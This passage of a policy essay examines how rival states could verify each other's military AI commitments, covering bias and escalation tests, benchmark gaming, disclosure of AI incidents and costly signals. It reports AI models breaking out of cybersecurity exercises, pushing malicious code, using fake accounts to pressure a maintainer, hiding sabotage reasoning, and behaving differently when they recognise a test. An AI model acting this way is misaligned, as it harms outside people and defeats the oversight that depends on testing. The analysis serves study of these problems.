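An obvious weakness of the bias score is that one side wrote the list. A Chinese institute could compile American government talking points, run the same procedure on American models and publish an equally precise number. The tester's instructions won't reassure Beijing either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, says the center will assess "adversary" systems and also help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards." Publishing every question would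 let critics judge whether the list was fair, but developers could then train their next models on it.

A reader who doubts a tester's impartiality can still learn from results that go against the tester's interests. In 2025 CAISI, a US government center, reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. CAISI would have been less likely to publish the later result if it only wanted to flatter American companies, so that result deserves more trust than the earlier one.

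China tests its own models too. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, rated 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025 and put nine of them at medium risk. But most of its published results do not name the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If CAICT named them, foreign testers could rerun the tests on those with public weights instead of relying on China's own report.

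### Tests of advice about war

A rival state cares more about whether a model would urge a general to open fire than about the model's political views. Researchers have tested this with invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, often in ways hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put more than 100 national security experts through an invented US-Chinese crisis and gave language models the same choices. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, some of them serious.

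*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) has a finer scale. It offers the models 30 moves, each with a number, such as 0 for returning all forces to their starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Only some of its seven scenarios have a deadline, so a tester can see whether time pressure changes the models' choices. The models used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly all the games.

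The Washington think tank CSIS tests AI models with a benchmark of several hundred foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. In the first results, from 2025, the models often recommended less aggressive action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. After CSIS added DeepSeek's model to the benchmark, its paper *Hawkish AI?* warned that off-the-shelf models have "inconsistent and often escalatory" preferences in crises.

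These results are a good reason not to let an off-the-shelf model advise on a nuclear crisis unsupervised. They are weaker evidence of how any armed force's own software will behave. Most of the models tested are a generation or more out of date, and a model playing a president in a game may make more dramatic choices than one summarising radar reports for a colonel. A defence ministry would also give its model different instructions and probably retrain it.

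### How a good score can mislead

A developer can train on the test. This may happen by accident, since published questions spread across the internet and end up in training data. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI found that the model was close to American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's own selection, which included unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind:

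| Test | Published? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Partly secret | 46% | 63% |
| Rewriting software (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% |

One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained on public tests, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek did. DeepSeek may have reported only the tests on which it did well, or its model may be better at mathematics than at puzzles. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked them after seeing the scores to make DeepSeek look bad.

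Training a model to pass the test would be especially easy for a promise about human control. If a public test checks whether a model asks for approval before recommending a strike, engineers can train it to ask whenever a prompt's wording resembles the test.

An owner can also submit a better-behaved version than the one it uses. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation in a popular public ranking, but released a different version for download. Users noticed within days because they could compare the two. Outsiders could not make that comparison for an armed force's targeting software. They would need proof that the tested system is the fielded one, which is hard to get. Openly released models have a related problem because users can remove the safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place and warned that the results might not match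 those from Z.ai's own service.

Test conditions also differ from those of war. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten long technical tasks that involved building working attacks, without saying that the purpose was malicious. A tester who had made only the openly malicious requests would have thought it much more cautious than it was. War would change the conditions far more, with jammed links, missing data and an enemy who studies the system to fool it. Testers can imitate some of these conditions, but they can't include tricks that the enemy hasn't used yet.

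### Models that recognise a test

The hardest failure to deal with is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An incident in Britain in July 2026 shows how much trouble this causes even when a state tests an ally's model with the developer's help.

UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in an exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and some safety filters were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's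 incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the incident in simulation and built 100 more simulated scenarios to see how often eight recent models would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Three newer Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs, and one of them never did (full report: Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

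The newer models' private reasoning also mentioned the possibility of being in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5's, which mentioned it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the large apparent improvement meant that the newer models were safer or just better at spotting the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

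Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real might do things it wouldn't do to real people, or it might behave the same way. Mythos 5 had wrongly decided that the software maintainer in July was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models' answers were a poor guide to their actions. They edited Mythos 5's notes until the model usually replied, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run. When they added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A government would learn almost nothing by asking a model like this about its commitment to human control. A result of zero attacks can also be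 misleading. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if the task had been easier.

The investigators knew this only because they could read the models' full reasoning. In an earlier test, UK AISI looked at cases where a Claude model called Mythos Preview continued sabotage begun earlier in a task. In 65% of them, the model reasoned privately about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. A rival's testers would probably see only how the model presented its work.

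Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem by fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. American researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to disguise a test as real work. An ally could do that by inserting a false warning into a joint exercise, with its partner's consent. A rival that inserted one into another country's real command system would risk starting a war. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to detect tests, a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, so a misleading score isn't evidence that the state meant to cheat.

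### How many tests a rare failure takes

Even a perfect test that no model could recognise would need a great many repetitions, because the failures that matter most are rare. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

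(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an AI system passes 100 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

A limit of one failure in 10,000 recommendations is not especially strict, since a system that made 1,000 recommendations a day in a war would still fail about once every ten days. Software can run 30,000 tests overnight, but if the tests check whether an officer catches the mistake, and each takes the officer ten minutes, they take 5,000 hours.

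The tests also have to be independent and reflect the conditions in which the system will be used. Running 100 scenarios 300 times each gives 30,000 results, but if a model's failures depend mostly on the scenario, those results are closer to 100 independent tests, and the 3% figure applies. If one wartime decision in 1,000 is made under a kind of jamming that always makes the system fail, the true failure rate is at least one in 1,000. A peacetime test set without that jamming could still produce 30,000 results without a failure.

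Recognition weakens the bound further. If a model spots a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the rest are informative:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

If a model passes 30,000 tests but recognizes 90% of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is one in 1,000, ten times weaker than if it had recognized none. This assumes that the tests it doesn't recognize are otherwise like the ones it does. If it recognizes every test, no number of tests can establish a bound.

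### From the model to the state

A test shows how a model tends to behave with particular instructions and tools, but the state decides which version to deploy, what to connect it to and whether an officer has to approve its recommendations. One country might use a cautious model that can launch missiles by itself, while another uses a reckless model whose recommendations a general has to approve. The first country's model would score better, but only the second country would be keeping to the Shenzhen understanding.

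A model's test score is no evidence of whether a state keeps its AI principles if states that keep them and states that break them would use the same model. This is roughly the case with open models, since anyone can download their weights. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military purchasing notices mentioned DeepSeek, so an American test of DeepSeek's models may provide some information about tools that the Chinese armed forces use. But the results apply as much to an American start-up that uses the same model as to the Chinese government.

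Test scores are evidence about a state's conduct when the state has made a promise about them. If a government says it never fields a model that failed a particular test, an outsider can disprove the claim by showing that a fielded model failed it. To do this, the outsider needs to know which models the armed forces use.

### What a realistic test gives away

More realistic military tests are more dangerous to share. A good test of an air-defence adviser would include radar tracks of missiles, airliners and decoys, along with the right response to each. Anyone who read it would learn what the state that wrote it thinks an attack looks like, how long that state is prepared to wait before deciding, and which decoys its sensors can't tell from real missiles. Sharing the scores would be even more dangerous, since they would show where the system fails. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here,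 because a test realistic enough to catch more than a few violations would also give the rival too much military advantage.

A neutral body could take secret scenarios from both sides and report only whether each system passed. But its staff would hold two countries' war plans, and foreign intelligence services would want to recruit them. Allies that have long shared secrets could come closer to a real test, although each would still have reasons to hold back the scenarios that exposed its worst weaknesses.

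False alarms that are already public might be a more practical starting point for rivals. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was wrong. American computers had raised a false alarm in 1979 after somebody loaded a training tape. Neither country would reveal much by testing its models on cases like these. But Petrov's story is in the training data of any large language model, so the testers would have to change the details enough that the model didn't recognise the story and repeat the answer known to be correct.

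## Incident disclosure and other confidence-building measures

In 2026 a false alarm involving AI nearly caused a clash between the United States and China. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN first reported the incident months later, on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

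As far as anyone has reported, people made every decision in this case. It would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions of the later Shenzhen understanding.

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can help prevent clashes of this kind, as long as both governments agree that an accidental war would be bad for them. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) traces the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Less than a year later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Both governments accepted that war might still come, but they wanted to avoid one caused by accident or misunderstanding.

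Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. India and China agreed on several for their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020, and at least 24 people died in the worst clash. The soldiers mostly avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

Different confidence-building measures suit different dangers. *AI and International Security* (2023), by Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, separates the risks of the technology itself from dangers between states, such as miscalculation and escalation. Better testing can prevent some malfunctions, while a phone line between governments helps only with the misunderstanding afterwards.

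### Proposals for military AI

Horowitz and Scharre discussed many possible confidence-building measures for military AI and gave the drawbacks of each. They offered the measures as ideas to examine and did not recommend any.

A declared policy is the easiest confidence-building measure to adopt. It shows other governments that officials have at least thought about a risk, and it gives cautious officials at home something to cite when they object to a project. If the government then does the opposite, it can discredit the principle as well as itself.

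A state can also declare how its machines will behave. A navy could announce that its uncrewed ships will fire back if anyone fires at them. If every navy programmed its ships to fire only when fired upon, none of the ships would start a fight. Rivals can't read the program, but they would notice if a ship fired first.

States could also publish how they test military AI while keeping the results secret, much as the United States does with its legal reviews of weapons. But a rival might use the published methods to make its own weapons more reliable, so a defence ministry would have to decide whether it would rather face those or weapons that malfunction.

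Another proposal is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. A light that means "autonomous" would not prove that a system is autonomous, because the owner can switch it on or off, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath is displaying the weapons themselves. If a weapon can switch in and out of autonomous mode, the light would also have to change with the mode. Human operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, with fatal results in some cases, and a foreign crew looking at a coloured light would probably do worse.

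States could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or the routes of airliners. This would often help most in areas that two states both claim, but each may worry that staying out would weaken its claim. An outsider can see a drone in a forbidden zone but can't see whether a person is steering it, so a ban on all uncrewed craft would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones alone.

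Horowitz and Scharre discuss a promise to keep every nuclear launch under human control and a ban on uncrewed bombers, fighters and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. They think cheating on the promise would do other states little harm, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in charge. For the same reason, nobody would learn much from a signature. The ban is easier to check, since bombers with cockpits look different from bombers without them.

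### What the Vienna Document requires

The most detailed CBMs for ordinary armed forces are in the Vienna Document, which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last revised in 2011. It covers forces in Europe and Central Asia. The United States and Russia both adopted it, though it doesn't apply to American territory, and China isn't a party. Its main procedures are:

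- Each December, states tell one another how their forces are organised and what major equipment they have.
- A state gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 large guns. At 13,000 troops it also has to invite observers.
- Any state can ask to inspect an area in another. The inspectors may arrive as little as 36 hours after the request and stay for 48 hours. No host has to accept more than three inspections a year.
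- A state worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours and then a meeting.
- A state that deploys a new type of major weapon demonstrates it to the others within a year.
- After a hazardous military incident, the state whose forces were involved should quickly tell the others what it knows.

The researcher Miotto has proposed extending the document to military AI. The rule on hazardous incidents would need hardly any change, because it already applies whether the cause was human error or a faulty program. Demonstrations would work for a new uncrewed vehicle, but states would have to decide whether a software update makes an old vehicle a new type. If it does, they might have to hold demonstrations every month.

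The thresholds for exercises would need replacing. A headquarters with 50 people and 5,000 small drones could hold an alarming exercise without coming near the 9,000-troop threshold. States would also be tempted to stay just under any new threshold. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have obliged them to invite observers. Several Western governments thought the real number was much higher. Nobody abroad would know if a state failed to announce an exercise that ran entirely on computers.

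The document's worst failure came in February 2022. On 11 February, Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask Russia about the forces near Ukraine's border. Russia didn't answer, and it invaded on 24 February. Its silence was some evidence that an invasion was coming, because a state holding a routine exercise could easily have explained itself. The evidence wasn't strong, since Russia had also stayed away from a meeting about its troop movements in April 2021 and did not invade that spring.

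### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce this danger, and their governments signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

Under the agreement, ships stay well clear of each other and use agreed signals. Crews don't simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and they don't shine searchlights at the bridge. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. After an incident, the two navies exchange information through their attachés, and their officers meet every year to go over the complaints.

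By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The agreement probably explains only part of the drop, since relations between the two countries also improved in the 1970s. It didn't end the harassment. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

Few rules about AI will be as easy to check as this agreement was. Whenever a captain broke it, the other navy was present, usually with a camera. The rules covered what ships did, so nobody had to investigate the captain's intentions.

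Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed ships and aircraft. It would set rules for visible behaviour, such as how a machine should respond to a warning. It might also include advance notice of autonomous systems in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. The agreement would fail if breaking the rules became too useful. For example, the old rules on capturing merchant ships collapsed in the First World War because a submarine that surfaced to follow them risked being sunk.

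The United States and China already have agreements like the Soviet one. They set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998 and adopted rules for encounters in the air and at sea in 2014, yet dangerous encounters have continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

The difference probably lies in what the two sides want. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail near each other's coasts, and rules made that safer for both. China objects to American patrols near its coast, so it has less interest in making them safer. There may be more common ground on AI. In February 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese military argued in print for CBMs with the United States, including some on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as a model.

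### Reporting a nuclear accident

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. On the morning of 28 April, workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Swedish officials began questioning the Soviet government, which announced the accident that evening.

Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and exactly where. It must then supply details as they become available, including the likely cause, the weather and the measurements. Each member names a contact point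 that is available at all hours.

The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and states can dispute whether an accident must be reported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. French and German specialists traced it to the region around the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government has admitted to one. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the responsible state could argue that it had no duty to report the release.

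Accidents with nuclear weapons are a bigger gap, because the convention allows states to report them but does not require it. The five official nuclear powers said they would report them anyway.

Even so, neighbouring countries can detect a large reactor accident with radiation monitors, as Sweden did after Chernobyl in 1986, even if the government responsible tries to hide it. An AI system that gives a general bad advice leaves no similar physical trace for other states to detect.

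### What counts as an AI incident

| Arrangement | What a state should report | How fast | How others might find out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies | No fixed deadline | The other navy is there |
| Vienna Document | Hazardous military incidents | Quickly; 48 hours to explain unusual activity | Satellites, inspections |
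| Nuclear notification convention | Releases that could affect safety abroad | Immediately | Radiation monitors |
| US-China channel of 2026 | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | No public deadline | Effects on foreign systems or forces, or a leak |

A definition of an AI incident could start with harm, such as an uncrewed boat ramming a patrol ship, and could also include near misses, models that escape their developers' control, or serious flaws that engineers find before they cause harm. Many definitions would exclude the case of the Chinese cargo ship, because no machine attacked anyone and the American forces never boarded the ship. A definition that covered every chatbot error in an intelligence office would produce too many reports for anyone to read.

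The state that had the incident will nearly always decide whether to report it, because at first nobody else knows about it. A list of examples of reportable incidents would limit its discretion. For instance, two governments could agree to report any case in which an uncrewed craft crossed the other's border or an AI error led armed forces to prepare action against the other's ships.

It is hard to disclose an incident both quickly and accurately. If a drone crosses a border, its owner may have only minutes to explain before somebody shoots at it, but finding out why an AI system misbehaved can take months. The UK AI Security Institute's incident happened in July 2026, and the full investigation came out in October. The nuclear convention calls for a short notice first and the details later. For AI, the short notice might be only "that drone is ours, nobody ordered it across, and we are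 trying to recall it."

The state also has to choose whom to tell. A private call to the affected government avoids public humiliation, which makes it easier to admit a mistake. But other countries then learn nothing from the incident and can't tell whether the state is keeping its promise to report.

There are plenty of reasons to tell nobody. A report may show a rival how to trigger the same failure, or how a navy tracks ships. It may end careers. A government may also fear that the other side won't believe it and will treat the call as an excuse for a deliberate attack. Some of these costs can be written as a rough inequality. Let *D* be what it costs a state to disclose an incident. As before, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes it and *F* is what exposure would cost. Let *m* be the chance that the other side sees the incident and mistakes it for an attack, and *H* the harm if it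 does. Disclosure pays as long as:

D < (q × F) + (m × H)

Suppose *D* is 3, *F* is 5 and *H* is 20. When a drone strays over a border, the chance of exposure might be 90% and the chance of a dangerous misreading 20%. The right-hand side is then 4.5 + 4, or 8.5, which is more than *D*, so the owner should tell the other state. In a near miss like the cargo ship, the other side has seen nothing, so *m* is zero. If the chance of a leak is 20%, the right-hand side is only 1, which is less than *D*, so the state keeps quiet.

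So even a well-designed channel will mostly carry news of incidents that the other side can already see. That is enough to prevent some wars, but it is much less useful for learning how often an armed force's AI fails, because near misses are usually more common than disasters.

Aviation has a partial answer. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who report promptly. States could similarly promise not to publish each other's reports or use them to demand compensation. That would lower *D*, although a government's military planners could still use what they learned from the reports.

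### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

Companies were more forthcoming than governments in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", explained that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

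Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly, rather than blaming the misconfiguration alone. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. These findings could be useful to defence planners in other countries, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test might do the same in a command centre, where exercises and real alerts look very similar.

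Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing"), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI"). OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

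Each of these cases affected an outside organisation, which might have found traces in its own logs and gone public, so the companies had a reason to disclose the incident first. If a model misbehaved only on its developer's computers, no outsider would have logs to check. The public record is therefore probably skewed towards failures that affected outsiders, which makes it a poor basis for estimating how often models fail.

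Even the published cases are hard to count. Anthropic's four incidents don't include the one the British testers reported. The companies decide what to count, investigate their own models and choose when to publish. An outsider comparing Anthropic's four incidents with Google's three victims would have to know how hard each company had looked, because the company that searched its logs most thoroughly could easily end up with the longest list.

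The Australian case also shows why governments might want an incident channel. Australia is an American ally, and the system held health statistics. If an American company's model had got into a Chinese ministry's computers during a crisis, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect an American cyberattack. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche similarly worried that a technical event could look like an attack because the United States and China have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common idea of how to respond.

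### The American-Chinese incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to create such a channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Their governments published separate descriptions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story that quotes both, allows a comparison:

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
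| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept using "AI", as did Xinhua, the official news agency, in a short bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). The two terms don't cover the same systems, so a lawyer could argue that an ordinary targeting program needn't be reported because it isn't superintelligent.

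Neither description mentions armed forces. Before the visit, Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

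The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". An AI error that leads to military preparations, like the one about the cargo ship, could fall under either arrangement, and officials on both sides might assume that someone else was calling the other government.

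EconoTimes found no public information on who will staff the channel, what qualifies as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reported in late September that the channel was still only a concept, that the US Treasury was leading for the Americans and that no Chinese body had clearly taken it on. It also said the two sides disagreed over who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security, with China opposing a threshold that one side could set alone. This is weak evidence, because Huxiu is a business website and the piece is one writer's post, but a dispute of this kind is to be expected.

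In October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in the Chinese side of the talks. The article proposed that the two countries use the November session to agree on which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. If this reflects official thinking, Beijing wants a more demanding reporting channel than either government has described.

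### The session due in November

China and the United States held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). What happened to the second dialogue is much less clear.

As late as 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for the next dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but it didn't explain what those were, and the site mostly summarises other outlets' news. On 24 November, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month.

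By 5 December, there seemed to be no public report that a separate session had taken place or produced a result, or that the channel was working. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the session, officials may have met quietly, or the date may have slipped. A government that wanted the channel to reassure anyone could easily announce that it is open.

### Calls that went unanswered

Past attempts to talk in a crisis are not encouraging. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls.

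The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone line in 2008, but this hasn't guaranteed that they talk in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Six months earlier, it had cancelled several military dialogues, including regular talks on maritime safety, because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

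American officials tend to see a hotline as most useful when relations are at their worst, but Beijing has often withheld contact at such times. Some Chinese analysts also worry that a dependable line would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking" between the two capitals, which would have to start well before anyone needed it.

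The AI channel may do somewhat better, because the country with the bad news would be the one calling. In 2023 Beijing turned down an American request to talk about something that had angered Beijing. A warning that an American model had escaped and was attacking Chinese hospitals would be much harder to ignore, but China would have to answer the call to learn what it was about. A written alert might work better, because the other side could read it without agreeing to talk.

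Regular test messages would help too. The operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow traditionally tested it every hour. If the other side answered all 30 test messages sent at random times, a state could be 95% confident that the other side misses less than about 10% of messages in ordinary conditions. The tests would reveal broken equipment and empty offices, but not whether a leader would order the staff not to answer in a crisis.

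### How much a disclosure proves

Supporters of confidence-building measures have a good case that they help prevent accidents. Modest early measures can also lead to better ones, because officials get to know each other and find out which definitions cause trouble.

Critics object that confidence-building measures let a government look responsible while giving up very little. It can attend a dialogue, publish a policy on testing and sign up to a hotline while it hands more decisions to software. Horowitz and Scharre accept part of this. They note that a more formal code of conduct could leave a country vulnerable if it held back on military AI because it believed its rivals were following the code. Democracies may be at particular risk, since they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign.

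Both can be right, because preventing accidents and proving compliance are different tasks. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting about incidents at sea while the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, and the meetings gave no evidence about the programme.

A disclosure can still be evidence of compliance if making it harms or embarrasses the state. A report that an uncrewed boat got lost in calm weather is too harmless to qualify. Disclosure is also stronger evidence when others could have exposed a failure to disclose. Suppose a government reports an embarrassing near miss that no outsider had noticed. If 30% of governments that take their principles seriously would do this and only 5% of the others would, the report has a likelihood ratio of 6. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that the government wasn't serious should lower that to about 4%. A year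 without reports can also be fairly good evidence of compliance if foreign monitors would have caught most serious incidents.

Without such monitors, a long silence can become suspicious, but only if observers know roughly how often incidents happen. Suppose a country's armed forces have a 60% chance of a reportable AI incident each year, and an honest government would report 80% of them. The chance of an honest government reporting nothing for five years is then 0.52^5, or about 4%. An observer who started out thinking the government was equally likely to be honest or to never report incidents should now be about 96% sure that it never reports them. But if the yearly chance of an incident is only 10%, an honest government would report nothing for five years about 66% of the time, and the observer should still think there is a 40% chance that the government is honest. Nobody outside the armed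 forces knows which rate is closer to the truth.

Under the Shenzhen understanding, a government that reported that its software had launched a major operation without a person involved would be confessing to a breach. The report should make its rival more worried about the software but also more inclined to believe the government's next report. If the rival punished the confession as severely as a breach it had discovered itself, the government probably wouldn't confess again.

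## What rivals and allies infer from conduct and costly commitments

A government that wants others to believe its promises about AI can send a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worth performing if the promises were false. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to any state, because its rivals become calmer and its allies more willing to help. A state is considering removing the unsupervised mode from all its armed drones in a way that a software update can't undo. If it never meant to use the mode, it loses 4, mostly on engineering. If it secretly planned to rely on the mode, it also loses the plan, for a total loss of 14.

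The honest state would gain 6 overall and the dishonest one would lose 4, so only the honest state removes the mode. But if the commitment costs both of them 4, as hosting a conference on responsible AI might, both gain 6 and both make it. The conference then proves nothing. A commitment separates the two kinds of state only if:

cost to an honest state < value of being believed < cost to a dishonest state

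A large sacrifice isn't enough to make a commitment informative. If both states lost 9 by making a commitment, they would lose more than twice as much as they do from the conference, and observers would learn no more. If a crisis raised the value of being believed from 10 to 15, the dishonest state would gain 1 by giving up its drones' unsupervised mode. Doing so would then no longer distinguish an honest state from a dishonest one, just when other states most wanted reassurance. Observers also have to guess all these numbers, and a rival may guess badly.

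### Four ways to pay

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon set out two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that they will suffer if they don't follow through, usually from voters at home. Or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders don't always behave as the model predicts.

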